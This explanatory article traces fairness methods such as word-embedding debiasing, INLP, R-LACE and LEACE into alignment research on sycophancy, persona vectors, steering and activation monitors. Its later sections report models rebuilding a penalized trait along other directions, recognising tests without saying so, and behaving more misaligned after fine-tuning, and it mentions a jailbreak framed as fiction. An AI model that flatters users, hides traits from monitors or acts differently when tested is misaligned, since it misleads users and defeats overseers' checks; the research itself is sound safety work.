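# Fairness methods reused in AI alignment and robustness

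## The shared problem: a variable the model should not use

Machine-learning models learn any pattern that helps them predict, including patterns their designers would prefer they ignore. Research on algorithmic fairness began with patterns tied to gender and race, and has produced methods for removing such variables from a model or training the model to ignore them. Researchers in AI robustness and alignment now apply the same or closely related methods to other variables, such as the background of a photograph, a user's stated opinion, a harmful persona, or knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

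The best-known fairness example comes from hiring. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, describes software that Amazon had been building since 2014 to score job applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Amazon edited the models to treat such terms neutrally. According to Dastin's sources, this did not guarantee that the models would avoid other ways of sorting candidates that could be discriminatory, and the models also favored verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which are more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. It said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

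In the alignment example, a user tells a chat assistant that he likes answer A, then asks what 2 + 2 is, where A is 5 and B is 4. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) build training examples of this kind in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. If the assistant picks B when the question comes alone but A when the remark comes with it, it has changed a correct answer because of something irrelevant to arithmetic. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) applies the label only when there is a cue from the user, a response that moves toward the cue, and a resulting loss of accuracy or independent judgment. *Check My Work?* (2025) studies sycophancy in education, where the cue is a student's own suggested answer.

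The tests for the two failures have the same form. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested language models as résumé screeners by giving them pairs of candidate profiles with matching education and work history but different names, then comparing callback rates. To test an assistant for sycophancy, researchers keep the question fixed and change only the user's stated opinion. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models for self-consistency, treats sycophancy as a failure of invariance in this sense and notes that a similar template covers social bias.

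Models still show gender bias in hiring, but its direction has changed. Of the thirteen models that Gao and colleagues tested for gender, the one from 2023 favored men, ten newer ones favored women by 0.18 to 5.8 percentage points, and two showed no clear gap.

### What the three fields are after

Fairness research tries to keep decisions about people free of discrimination. *Fairness and Machine Learning*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes discrimination as wrongful consideration on the basis of group membership. Much of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as wrongful. A variable can be off limits even when it predicts well. For example, US law bars credit-scoring models from using race or sex as an input, even if it would make them more accurate.

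Robustness research has the more practical aim of keeping a model accurate on data that differ from its training data. For this purpose, the model should not use a variable if its connection with the right answer will not hold in the new data.

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, including in situations that the training examples don't cover. Some of the variables a model should not use are features of the prompt. Irpan and colleagues describe a model that refuses a direct request for help with a bomb but complies when the same request is written as realistic fiction. Other variables are inside the model, such as stored dangerous knowledge.

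These different reasons for ignoring a variable limit the parallel. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, point out that cues are sometimes right. A user who says "I believe the answer is B" may know something, and a good assistant should accept correct suggestions while resisting wrong ones. A résumé screener, however, is expected to ignore gender even when using it would help. So a method that teaches a model to ignore a variable completely may suit the screener but be too blunt for the assistant.

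### Terms that recur

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as gender or race, that a decision should not depend on. According to *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a chapter from Stanford's MSE 125 course, the attributes protected by US law include race, color, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability, and the list varies by statute.

The obvious remedy is to delete the attribute from the model's inputs, and the chapter uses a simulation of 5,000 people to show why that falls short. One can read it as a story about loans. Each applicant belongs at random to group 0 or group 1 and has some ability to repay, which does not depend on group. Each also lives in a ZIP code, reduced here to a single score, and the data follow two rules:

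- ZIP score = 0.8 × ability + 0.8 × group + noise
- log-odds of repaying = ability + 0.5 × group

About 50% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 repay. A model with all three inputs predicts repayment rates that differ between the groups by 10.5 percentage points. A model with only the ZIP score predicts rates that differ by 14.7 points, even though it has no column for group. The second model also lacks the ability figure, and that must account for some of the widening, so the two numbers do not isolate the effect of dropping group. ZIP code is acting as a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about the forbidden one, as first names do for sex.

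A causal graph is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. In the loan example, group and ability each have arrows to both ZIP code and repayment. No arrow runs from ZIP code to repayment, so the example shows that a variable can predict an outcome well without affecting it. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and cuts the arrows that lead into it. If a lender could move every applicant to the same ZIP code, the ZIP-only model's predictions would change but repayment would not.

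A counterfactual describes what would have happened in a single case if one variable had been different. For example, an applicant from group 0 with an ability of 0 and no noise has a ZIP score of 0. If she had belonged to group 1, with the same ability and noise, her score would have been 0.8, and the ZIP-only model would have rated her a better risk. Barocas and colleagues phrase the question as a court might: "Would she have been accepted but for her gender?" Some causal methods also separately judge the effects that pass along different arrows, called path-specific effects.

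An experimenter can run the counterfactual for an assistant by deleting the user's remark and asking again. Nobody can rerun a person's life with another gender, so hiring audits change the name on the résumé instead. This alters a signal of gender, but the name may also convey other things. Even for prompts, a neutral version isn't always available. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) mentions a model's sensitivity to the order of the answer choices, which has no neutral version because the choices must come in some order.

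Ignoring an attribute can also be defined in more than one way. Demographic parity requires that a model give positive decisions at the same rate in every group. Equalized odds requires equal error rates across groups among people with the same true outcome. The Stanford chapter compares such criteria on COMPAS, a score that judges in Broward County, Florida, used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the score marked 42% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants as high risk. Among those it marked as high risk, 65% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants went on to reoffend. Critics of the score cited the first comparison and its maker relied on the second, and both calculations were correct.

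A spurious feature is one that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. One of the two standard examples in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) is a set of handwritten digits in which color matches the label about 85% of the time in training but only 10% in the test. Shape, the feature the model should use, matches 75% of the time in both, because the designers flipped a quarter of the labels. A model that minimizes its average training error will rely on color.

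The other example, a dataset called Waterbirds, contains photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Most birds appear against their usual habitat, so a model can usually predict the type of bird from the background alone. A group is a subset of examples that share chosen characteristics, and here bird type and background define four groups. Only 56 training images show a water bird on land. A model can misclassify all of them with almost no effect on its average accuracy, just as a screener can look accurate overall while it serves one small set of applicants badly.

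At each layer, a neural network encodes its input as a vector of numbers, called a representation or an activation. Real representations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a résumé screener's representations average (3, 5) for men and (3, 1) for women. The difference between the averages is (0, 4), which gives a direction, a line in the space of representations along which a concept varies. Here the concept is gender, and it varies along the second number. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on representations to test whether they contain a given piece of information. In this example, a probe could guess "man" whenever the second number exceeds 3. If it guessed accurately, that would show that the representations contain information about gender, but not that the screener uses it.

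Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset. Chua and colleagues collect a language model's responses to plain questions, add to each question a suggestion favoring a randomly chosen answer, which is sometimes correct, and fine-tune the model to give its original response anyway.

The methods fall into five families. Concept erasure edits representations so that a chosen concept can no longer be read from them. The strict version requires that no linear probe can recover the concept, a condition called linear guardedness. Adversarial removal trains a model alongside a second network that tries to recover the unwanted variable from the model's representations, and penalizes the model whenever that network succeeds. Worst-group training minimizes the error on whichever group currently has the highest error, instead of the average error. Causal analysis draws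 a causal graph and determines which effects of a variable on a decision to allow. Methods based on counterfactual examples build pairs of inputs that differ only in the unwanted variable and train the model to treat both alike.

### Where a method came from

A resemblance between a safety method and a fairness method is not enough to show that one came from the other. In *About the book*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note "rediscovery and simultaneous discovery" within the fairness field alone, and both are presumably more likely between separate fields.

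The clearest link is direct borrowing, where a paper on safety or robustness cites fairness work and adapts it. Creager and colleagues say that fairness research on people of unknown group membership inspired their method, which sorts training examples into groups when nobody has labeled them. Fairness researchers sometimes propose the transfer themselves. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a thesis, develops a model of biased human preferences and suggests extending it in future work to reward models, which learn from human comparisons how to score a language model's answers.

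Both fields may instead have drawn on an older common source. Irpan and colleagues trace their training method to consistency regularization, in which, for example, an image model learns to produce similar activations for a picture and a rotated copy of it. They mention no fairness research in their survey of related work, even though fairness researchers also train models on pairs of altered inputs. This omission is consistent with a common source, but equally consistent with the remaining possibility, that the two fields reached the same idea separately. We would need to know what the fairness researchers had read to decide between the two.

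Similar mathematics does not prove that one field borrowed from the other either, because researchers can arrive at the same condition independently. For example, a table by Creager and colleagues pairs robustness methods with fairness criteria. It matches invariant risk minimization, a robustness method, with group sufficiency, a fairness criterion, because both require that inputs with the same representation have the same expected label in every group.

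Shared vocabulary is an even worse guide. Chua and colleagues use "bias" in their title to mean any feature of a prompt that pulls a model toward an answer, including black squares beside the correct options in the worked examples. Their paper does mention social bias, in a sentence on earlier attempts to make models less sensitive to various biases, which shows that they knew of such work but not that they built on it. Each case below therefore includes which of the three links holds and the evidence for it. An explicit acknowledgment counts for a good deal and a passing citation for much less, and the question stays open where the papers don't settle it.

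## Erasing gender from word vectors

Many language programs start by using a table called a word embedding to turn each word into a vector. An algorithm builds the table from a large body of text by tracking which words often appear near each other, so words with similar meanings end up with similar vectors. Differences between vectors also carry meaning. "Man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen", so a program can use arithmetic to complete the analogy "man is to king as woman is to ..."

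Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found that vector arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ..." with "homemaker". They studied a popular embedding, trained on Google News articles, that represents each word with 300 numbers. They generated the 150 word pairs that best matched the pair "she" and "he", and showed each to ten crowd workers in the US. At least five of the ten workers judged 29 of the pairs stereotypical, such as "nurse" and "surgeon", and 72 appropriate, such as "queen" and "king".

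The researchers worried about the effects of using these vectors in other software. Suppose someone searches for a computer science PhD student, and two students' web pages are identical except for the names Mary and John. Because the embedding places computing terms closer to male names, a search engine that uses it could rank John's page above Mary's.

### Removing one direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues first looked for a gender direction. They took ten pairs of words, such as she/he, daughter/son and Mary/John, and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. The ten differences are not parallel, partly because some words have other uses, as in "man the station". So they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction accounted for most of the variance, and they took it as the gender direction, g.

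For any word that should be neutral, they then subtracted the part of its vector w that lies along g:

- w′ = w − (w · g) g

The method rescales the resulting vector to length 1, then adjusts gendered pairs such as grandmother/grandfather so that a neutral word like "babysit" is equally far from both. Words that are gendered by definition keep their gender component, so somebody has to decide which words those are. The researchers picked 218 from dictionary definitions and trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 words in a vocabulary of 3 million.

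After the edit, crowd workers judged 6% of the top 150 analogies to be stereotypes, down from 19%. The edited embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to ..." with "physician" instead of "nurse". Scores on three standard benchmarks barely changed, from 62.3, 54.5 and 57.0 to 62.4, 54.1 and 57.0.

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could also affect the distances between neutral words. In the original embedding, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", presumably because "receptionist" and "softball" both lean female. After the edit, "receptionist" dropped out of the five occupations nearest the softball end of the softball–football axis, and "infielder" and "major leaguer" moved in. But they had no ground truth for how much of such a similarity was due to gender, so their evidence was a handful of examples.

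### The groups remain

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured this indirect bias and found that most of it remained. They tested the edited embedding and a second one, gender-neutral GloVe, which was trained to concentrate gender information in the last number of each vector so that users could drop it.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) labeled words as male-biased or female-biased by their position on the he–she direction in the original embedding, leaving out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. Then they ran three kinds of test on the debiased vectors. In the first, an algorithm sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters without seeing the labels. In the second, a nonlinear classifier learned from 1,000 labeled words and predicted the labels of 4,000 others. In the third, they counted how many of a word's nearest neighbors were male-biased and correlated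 this with the word's original bias.

| Test | Projection, before | Projection, after | Ordinary GloVe | Gender-neutral GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Accuracy on unseen words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation with neighbors' bias | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |

Guessing would give about 50% on the first two tests. The scores are high because removing one direction out of 300 barely changes the distance between most pairs of words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A résumé classifier could therefore learn to mark down one female-associated word and mark down others as well, much as Amazon's models favored verbs that were more common on men's résumés.

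It's not clear how much of this similarity should be removed. Nurses and caregivers do related work, and an embedding that lost that connection would be worse. So the clustering result alone can't separate leftover stereotype from ordinary meaning. But the distinction doesn't help when a classifier is supposed to be unable to use gender, because the gender information is in the embedding either way.

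### Repeating the projection

Goldberg and Gonen were also among the authors of the next method. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, stopped choosing gender directions by hand and let classifiers find them. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeats a simple loop:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. It scores a vector x by the product w · x, where w is its list of weights.
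2. Replace every x by x − (w · x) w / (w · w). The classifier's score is now zero for every word. The set of vectors that score zero is the classifier's nullspace, which gives the method its name.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors, and continue until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

The stopping point is the linear guardedness of the first section, which this paper defines in terms of accuracy.

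Removing learned gender directions from GloVe vectors over 35 rounds lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds lowered it to 54.4%, whereas removing ten directions defined by hand-picked pairs such as she/he lowered it only to 80.7%. The gender clusters that Gonen and Goldberg had found also disappeared. A word's neighbors still partly revealed its gender bias, with a correlation of 0.734, down from 0.852. A small neural network also recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, since the method only blocks linear classifiers.

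They also tested the method on predicting a person's profession, out of 28, using 393,423 short biographies from the web. They measured bias as the gap in true-positive rates between men and women, such as how much more often the classifier correctly identifies male surgeons than female surgeons. They combined the gaps for all professions into a root-mean-square average. With representations from BERT, a language model that turns text into vectors, INLP reduced this average from 0.184 to 0.095. This took 300 classifiers, and accuracy on professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

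Even if a classifier cannot predict gender from the vectors across the whole dataset, it could still tell men from women within a profession, such as nursing. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained each round's classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession.

### Finding the one direction that matters

Each round of INLP removes a direction, along with anything else that direction encoded. Two 2022 papers showed that most of these rounds were unnecessary.

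Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set the problem up as a game between two players. One player chooses the weights θ of a linear classifier to make its loss as small as possible. The other chooses a projection P, which may remove at most k directions, to make the same loss as large as possible:

- min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(y, θ · Px)

Here y is the gender label and the sum runs over the data. INLP finds the best classifier, removes its direction and repeats, so it doesn't search for the projection that does the most damage to all classifiers. The game is hard to solve directly because the average of two projections is usually not a projection, which leaves gaps in the set of allowed moves. R-LACE, a relaxed version of the game, fills the gaps by allowing those averages too, and then alternates small steps for each player.

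On GloVe vectors, removing one direction with R-LACE brought linear gender prediction down to about 50%. INLP had not got there after removing 20. The comparison on the BERT biographies, where always guessing the more common gender is right 53.52% of the time, was similar:

| Representation | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Gap between genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.32% | 79.14% | 0.145 |
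| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.48% | 78.86% | 0.109 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.21% | 71.94% | 0.099 |

R-LACE hides gender with almost no loss of accuracy, but it also reduces the gap slightly less. With a BERT model fine-tuned to predict professions, R-LACE cut gender accuracy from 96.89% to 54.59%, but the gap fell only from 0.123 to 0.117. So a representation can stop revealing gender to linear classifiers while decisions made from it remain almost as unequal as before. According to the R-LACE paper, the connection between hiding gender and reducing the gap is not clear cut.

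Erasure can also have the surprising effect of adding a feature to every example. When R-LACE was applied to the raw pixels of face photographs to stop a linear classifier from detecting glasses, it put something like a pair of sunglasses on every face. This hides who originally wore glasses as effectively as removing the glasses would.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler method, mean projection, which projects out the difference between the two class averages. One projection guarded gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the neighbors of randomly chosen words less. INLP scored better on a test of stereotyped associations, but most of its extra effects came after linear guarding was complete, so the paper questions whether the later rounds were removing subtler forms of bias.

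Gonen and Goldberg's objection applies to these more efficient methods too. In *Is Probing All You Need?*, Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023) applied R-LACE to word representations from BERT. A linear probe's accuracy fell from 99.95% to 48.7%, as intended, but the correlation between a word's bias and its neighbors' bias fell only from 0.638 to 0.601. The score on a standard test of whether male-associated words sit closer to career words, and female-associated words to family words, fell from 1.17 to 1.13, where anything above 0.8 counts as high.

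### Equal means

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) explains exactly, for linear classifiers, why removing one direction is enough and which direction that is. The paper offers the method for both fairness, where it can prevent a classifier from using gender or race, and interpretability, where it lets a researcher delete a concept from a model and watch what changes. The method descends directly from fairness work. Ravfogel is a coauthor, the paper compares LEACE with his two earlier methods, and its first test uses the same biographies.

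Let X be the representation and Z the label, such as gender. Belrose and colleagues prove that these conditions are equivalent:

- No linear predictor of Z has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss.
- The mean of X is the same in every class.
- Every component of X has zero covariance with Z.

A loss is convex if its graph curves upward or is straight, so that the loss at the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their two losses. People normally train linear classifiers with convex losses.

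To prove that equal means are enough, take any linear predictor b + AX and any convex loss L. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Apply it to the members of one class i, whose mean is μᵢ:

- E( L(b + AX, i) | Z = i ) ≥ L(b + Aμᵢ, i)

If all classes have the same mean μ, the right-hand side is L(b + Aμ, i). That is the loss from predicting b + Aμ for everybody, which is a constant. Averaging over the classes, the linear predictor's loss is at least as high as that of this constant, so it cannot beat the best constant. ∎

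The other direction uses calculus. Suppose a constant prediction is optimal for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Then the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights A must be zero at A = 0, and working this out shows that it can only be zero if the class means coincide. The link to covariance is a single line of algebra. If Zᵢ is 1 for members of class i and 0 for everyone else, then

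- Cov(Xⱼ, Zᵢ) = P(Z = i) × ( E(Xⱼ | Z = i) − E(Xⱼ) )

which is zero exactly when the class mean equals the overall mean.

The theorem applies to convex losses, so it doesn't quite carry over to accuracy, which is not convex. Suppose there are two equally large classes with one number per person. In class A the values are −1, −1 and 2, and in class B they are 1, 1 and −2. Both means are 0, so no linear predictor can beat a constant on any convex loss. Yet a rule that assigns positive values to B and negative values to A is right two thirds of the time. Logistic regression would not find this rule, since its best weight here is zero, but a direct search for the most accurate threshold would.

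### Whitening, projecting and unwhitening

The theorem makes erasure a matter of linear algebra. A map that sends x to Px + b guards the concept exactly when P sends every column of Σ_XZ to zero, where Σ_XZ is the table of covariances between the representation and the label. Many maps do this, mean projection among them. Belrose and colleagues looked for the one that changes the representations least, measured by mean squared distance, and found a formula for it:

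- r(x) = x − W⁺ Q W (x − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean of X, W is the whitening matrix, W⁺ reverses W, and Q is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ_XZ. The formula works in three steps:

1. Whitening subtracts the mean and multiplies by W. In the new coordinates every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated.
2. Projecting with Q picks out the part of the whitened vector that covaries with the label. With two classes, this is the part along the line joining the two whitened class means.
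3. Unwhitening with W⁺ turns that part back into the original coordinates, and the method subtracts it from x.

A small example shows what whitening is for. Suppose representations have two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and there are two classes of equal size with means (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the overall mean is (0, 0). Over the whole population, x₁ and x₂ each have variance 2, and their covariance is 1.

The whitening matrix has rows (0.79, −0.21) and (−0.21, 0.79), so the class means move to (0.79, −0.21) and (−0.79, 0.21). For a general point, the part of the whitened vector along this line is (x₁ − x₂/2) times (0.79, −0.21). Unwhitening turns (0.79, −0.21) back into (1, 0). LEACE therefore subtracts (x₁ − x₂/2, 0) from each point and sends

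- (x₁, x₂) to (x₂/2, x₂)

Both classes now have mean (0, 0), because x₂ averages zero in each. The mean squared change is the average of (x₁ − x₂/2)², which is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

An orthogonal projection would delete x₁, sending (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂). This also equalizes the means, but the mean squared change is 2, the variance of x₁. LEACE makes a smaller change by using the correlation between x₁ and x₂. It replaces x₁ with x₂/2, the best linear guess at x₁ from x₂. Using x₂ is safe because it has no covariance with the class label.

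INLP does worst on this example. A least-squares classifier has weights proportional to (2, −1), which differ from the direction between the means because the classifier also uses x₂ to cancel some of the noise in x₁. Projecting out (2, −1) leaves the class means at (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, −0.4), so a new classifier can still separate them. The second round removes the only direction left, which moves every point to (0, 0) and makes the mean squared change 4.

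### Testing LEACE on gender and on grammar

Belrose and colleagues repeated the biography test with a frozen BERT model. After LEACE, a logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance. R-LACE came close, but LEACE was about a hundred times faster because it uses a formula instead of training. LEACE lowered the profession classifier's score from 79.3% to 77.3% and the gap between genders from 0.198 to 0.084.

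However, refitting the profession classifier on the erased representations raised its accuracy to 78.1% and widened the gap to 0.158, which undid most of the apparent gain in fairness. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers linear prediction of gender over the whole population but not error rates within each profession.

LEACE has also been used in interpretability, to erase part of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Earlier researchers had erased it from BERT with INLP, reasoning that if erasing a concept damages the model's predictions, the model must have been using it. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions without fully hiding the 18 part-of-speech categories, while LEACE needed to remove 17. Erasure did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. Because INLP removes so many dimensions, it is hard to know whether its result reflects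 the loss of part of speech or of other information removed with it.

LEACE removes so little from a language model's activations that it can be applied at every layer, a procedure called concept scrubbing. The erasers can't all be fitted in advance, because erasing at one layer changes what all the later layers receive. Concept scrubbing therefore goes through the layers in order, fitting LEACE to each layer's activations and applying it before passing the edited activations to the next layer.

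They scrubbed part of speech from seven models in the LLaMA and Pythia families. The table gives the loss for three of them in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. They also compared LEACE with spectral attribute removal (SAL), an earlier method that projects orthogonally and does not whiten.

| Model | No erasure | Random directions | LEACE | SAL |
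|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

Random erasure had almost no effect, so the models seem to depend on linear information about part of speech. A researcher who used only SAL would have overestimated this dependence. I'd be more careful about the Pythia results.

The scrubbed Pythia 12B does worse than a model that ignores context and predicts each word only from its overall frequency, which scores 2.66 on Pythia's text. Removing part-of-speech information alone should not do that much damage, so the edit probably also disrupted largely unrelated computations.

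Belrose and colleagues did not scrub gender from a whole language model. They call for tests on concepts much narrower than part of speech, and suggest that developers might eventually scrub a concept during training, so that the network has to learn without using it. They also warn that the network might learn to encode the concept nonlinearly, in a form LEACE would miss.

### Keeping what the task needs

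LEACE makes the smallest possible change to the representations, but it takes no account of which parts of them matter for the job at hand. If profession and gender covary with overlapping parts of the representation, erasing gender also weakens the signal for profession. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition to deal with this. Their method, SPLINCE, looks for a projection P that satisfies both

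- PΣ_XZ = 0, so that the concept has no covariance with the result, and
- PΣ_XY = Σ_XY, so that the task label Y has exactly the same covariance with the result as it had before.

In the two-number example, suppose the task label has covariance 1 with both x₁ and x₂. LEACE's output (x₂/2, x₂) has covariances of 0.5 and 1 with the label, while orthogonal projection leaves covariances of 0 and 1. SPLINCE maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂), which keeps both covariances at 1 but produces a mean squared change of 2, compared with 1.5 for LEACE.

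The condition applies to each covariance separately. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), which derives the constraints of LEACE and SPLINCE within one framework, notes that preserving only the overall size of the task covariance would be a weaker requirement. For example, changing covariances of 1 and 1 to 0 and 1.41 preserves their overall size but removes the signal that a classifier relying on x₁ would use.

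All three outputs in the example depend only on x₂, so a linear classifier trained from scratch on any of them, with no penalty on large weights, could make the same predictions. In that case, SPLINCE would have no advantage over LEACE. The choice between SPLINCE and LEACE matters when the components that use the representation stay fixed, like the later layers of a frozen language model, or when training penalizes large weights.

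No projection P can meet both conditions if the task label covaries with the representation along the same direction as gender does, because P would have to send that direction to zero and also leave it unchanged.

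## Erasing unwanted behavior from language models

Fairness researchers test whether they have erased gender from a representation by checking whether a classifier can still tell men from women. Safety researchers usually start with a behavior, such as flattering users, inventing facts or giving reckless advice. They also look for a direction in the model's activations, but they find it by making the model behave in two contrasting ways, and they judge an edit by what the model writes afterward.

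The usual way to find such a direction is a difference in means, as with the résumé screener's gender direction, but here the two averages come from contrasting behaviors of the model itself. If the activations at some layer average (3, 4) over flattering answers and (3, 0) over frank ones, the direction is the difference, (0, 4).

A researcher can then use the direction for steering or projection. Steering adds a multiple of the difference to every activation. Subtracting half of it, for example, moves the flattering average to (3, 2) and the frank one to (3, −2). Projection removes each activation's component along the direction, which moves both averages to (3, 0).

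Only projection erases a concept in the sense of the LEACE theorem, which requires the two groups to have equal means. Steering leaves the means as far apart as before, so a new probe could separate flattering from frank answers just as well. Steering can still change what the model writes, because the output of later layers depends on each activation's position.

Projection doesn't guarantee good behavior either. The theorem covers linear classifiers at the edited layer, but the rest of the model is nonlinear and may rebuild the trait from other parts of the activation. So researchers test the outputs, usually by having a second language model grade them.

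The grades depend heavily on the grader's instructions. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, had the same model grade 30,000 texts twice for signs that the writer had noticed a test. When given strict definitions for each score from 0 to 3, the grader found such signs in about 3–6% of texts from the fully trained Olmo models. When asked only for a number from 0 to 100, it found them in 57–67%, mostly because it counted ordinary reasoning about an assigned role. Gender prediction accuracy doesn't have this ambiguity, because each biography comes with a gender label.

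### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues turned the difference in means into a general procedure in *Persona Vectors* (2025). According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the procedure needs only a plain-language description of a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate (state invented facts).

The first step is to extract the vector. One set of instructions tells the model to show the trait and another tells it not to, and the model answers questions under each. Researchers read the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, and average it over the words of each response. If h is this average for one response at a chosen layer, the persona vector is

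- v = (mean of h over responses that show the trait) − (mean of h over responses that do not)

Developers can then use the vector v to monitor the model. They project a new activation h onto v, computing h · v divided by the length of v, to score how far the activation lies toward the trait. In the example above, an activation of (5, 3) scores 3. If the score rises during a conversation or a round of training, developers might learn that the model is drifting before they read any of its answers.

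To suppress the trait, they replace h with h + αv, where α is negative, at the chosen layer while the model generates text. The weights stay the same, and a developer can change α from one conversation to the next.

In the last use, preventative steering, developers who must fine-tune on data that might teach a bad trait add the trait's vector during training and remove it afterward. Suppose fitting the data requires activations to move 4 units toward the trait. Without steering, the weights have to learn the whole shift. If the vector supplies 3 units, the weights need to learn only 1, and only that 1 remains once the vector is removed. This example is greatly simplified, since nobody knows the required shift in advance and training can fit the same data in many ways.

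By the same arithmetic, subtracting the vector during training should backfire, because the weights would have to learn 7 units to end up at 4. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found an effect like this when they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on data that made it misbehave. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that steering away from the bad persona during training raised the rate of misaligned answers from 24% to 51%, while a random vector of the same size lowered it. They ran each condition only once.

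Chen and colleagues also tried penalizing the model during training for moving along the trait direction. According to Nadaf, this failed because the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. Fairness researchers had encountered another form of this problem when a small neural network recovered gender from word vectors after INLP had stopped linear classifiers from detecting it.

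Persona vectors don't exist for every trait. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried the method on 53 traits in two open models. They counted a trait as steerable if the model showed it only weakly by default and adding the vector made it clearly stronger. By that standard, 28 traits were steerable in Qwen3-8B and 18 in gpt-oss-20b. The models already showed most of the others, including all nine traits useful for carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness.

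gpt-oss-20b refused to write examples showing the "evil" trait, so one side of the subtraction had no examples. But a vector taken from a fine-tuned version of the model did bring out the trait in the original, so a failed extraction doesn't show that a model is incapable of the behavior.

### Directions that fail to predict behavior

A monitor is useful only if its score correlates with the behavior. Several researchers have tested this on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Developers don't want a model's behavior to depend on whether a conversation is a test, much as they don't want a résumé screener's decisions to depend on gender.

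Heidari and colleagues studied six open models. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues (2025), in which the two prompts differed only in whether they were framed as a test or as real use. The difference in mean activations between the two framings gave the direction. This direction also distinguished new test questions from real conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer in every model, while random directions stayed near 0.5. AUROC here is the probability that the direction ranks a randomly chosen test question and a randomly chosen real conversation in the right order, so 0.5 is chance.

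The learned direction did much worse at predicting what the models wrote. The strict grader described above scored three responses to each of 1,000 test prompts for explicit signs of awareness. The correlation between a prompt's position along the direction and this score was below 0.19 at every layer of every model. In four of the six models, the learned direction's best correlation was lower than that of the random directions, and in the other two it was only slightly higher. At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored zero, which left little variation for any direction to predict.

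Even so, adding the direction during generation raised the average score by 0.2 to 1.5 points in the steered models. So moving activations along a direction can change a behavior even when we can't use the direction to predict which prompts will produce it.

A model might also recognize a test without mentioning it, leaving a grader nothing to find. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognized an evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its written reasoning. This gave them a label for every prompt. The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and in 14.8% of answers to real users' messages. When the system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) stated that the exchange was not an evaluation,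 the rate fell below 1% on every dataset they tried.

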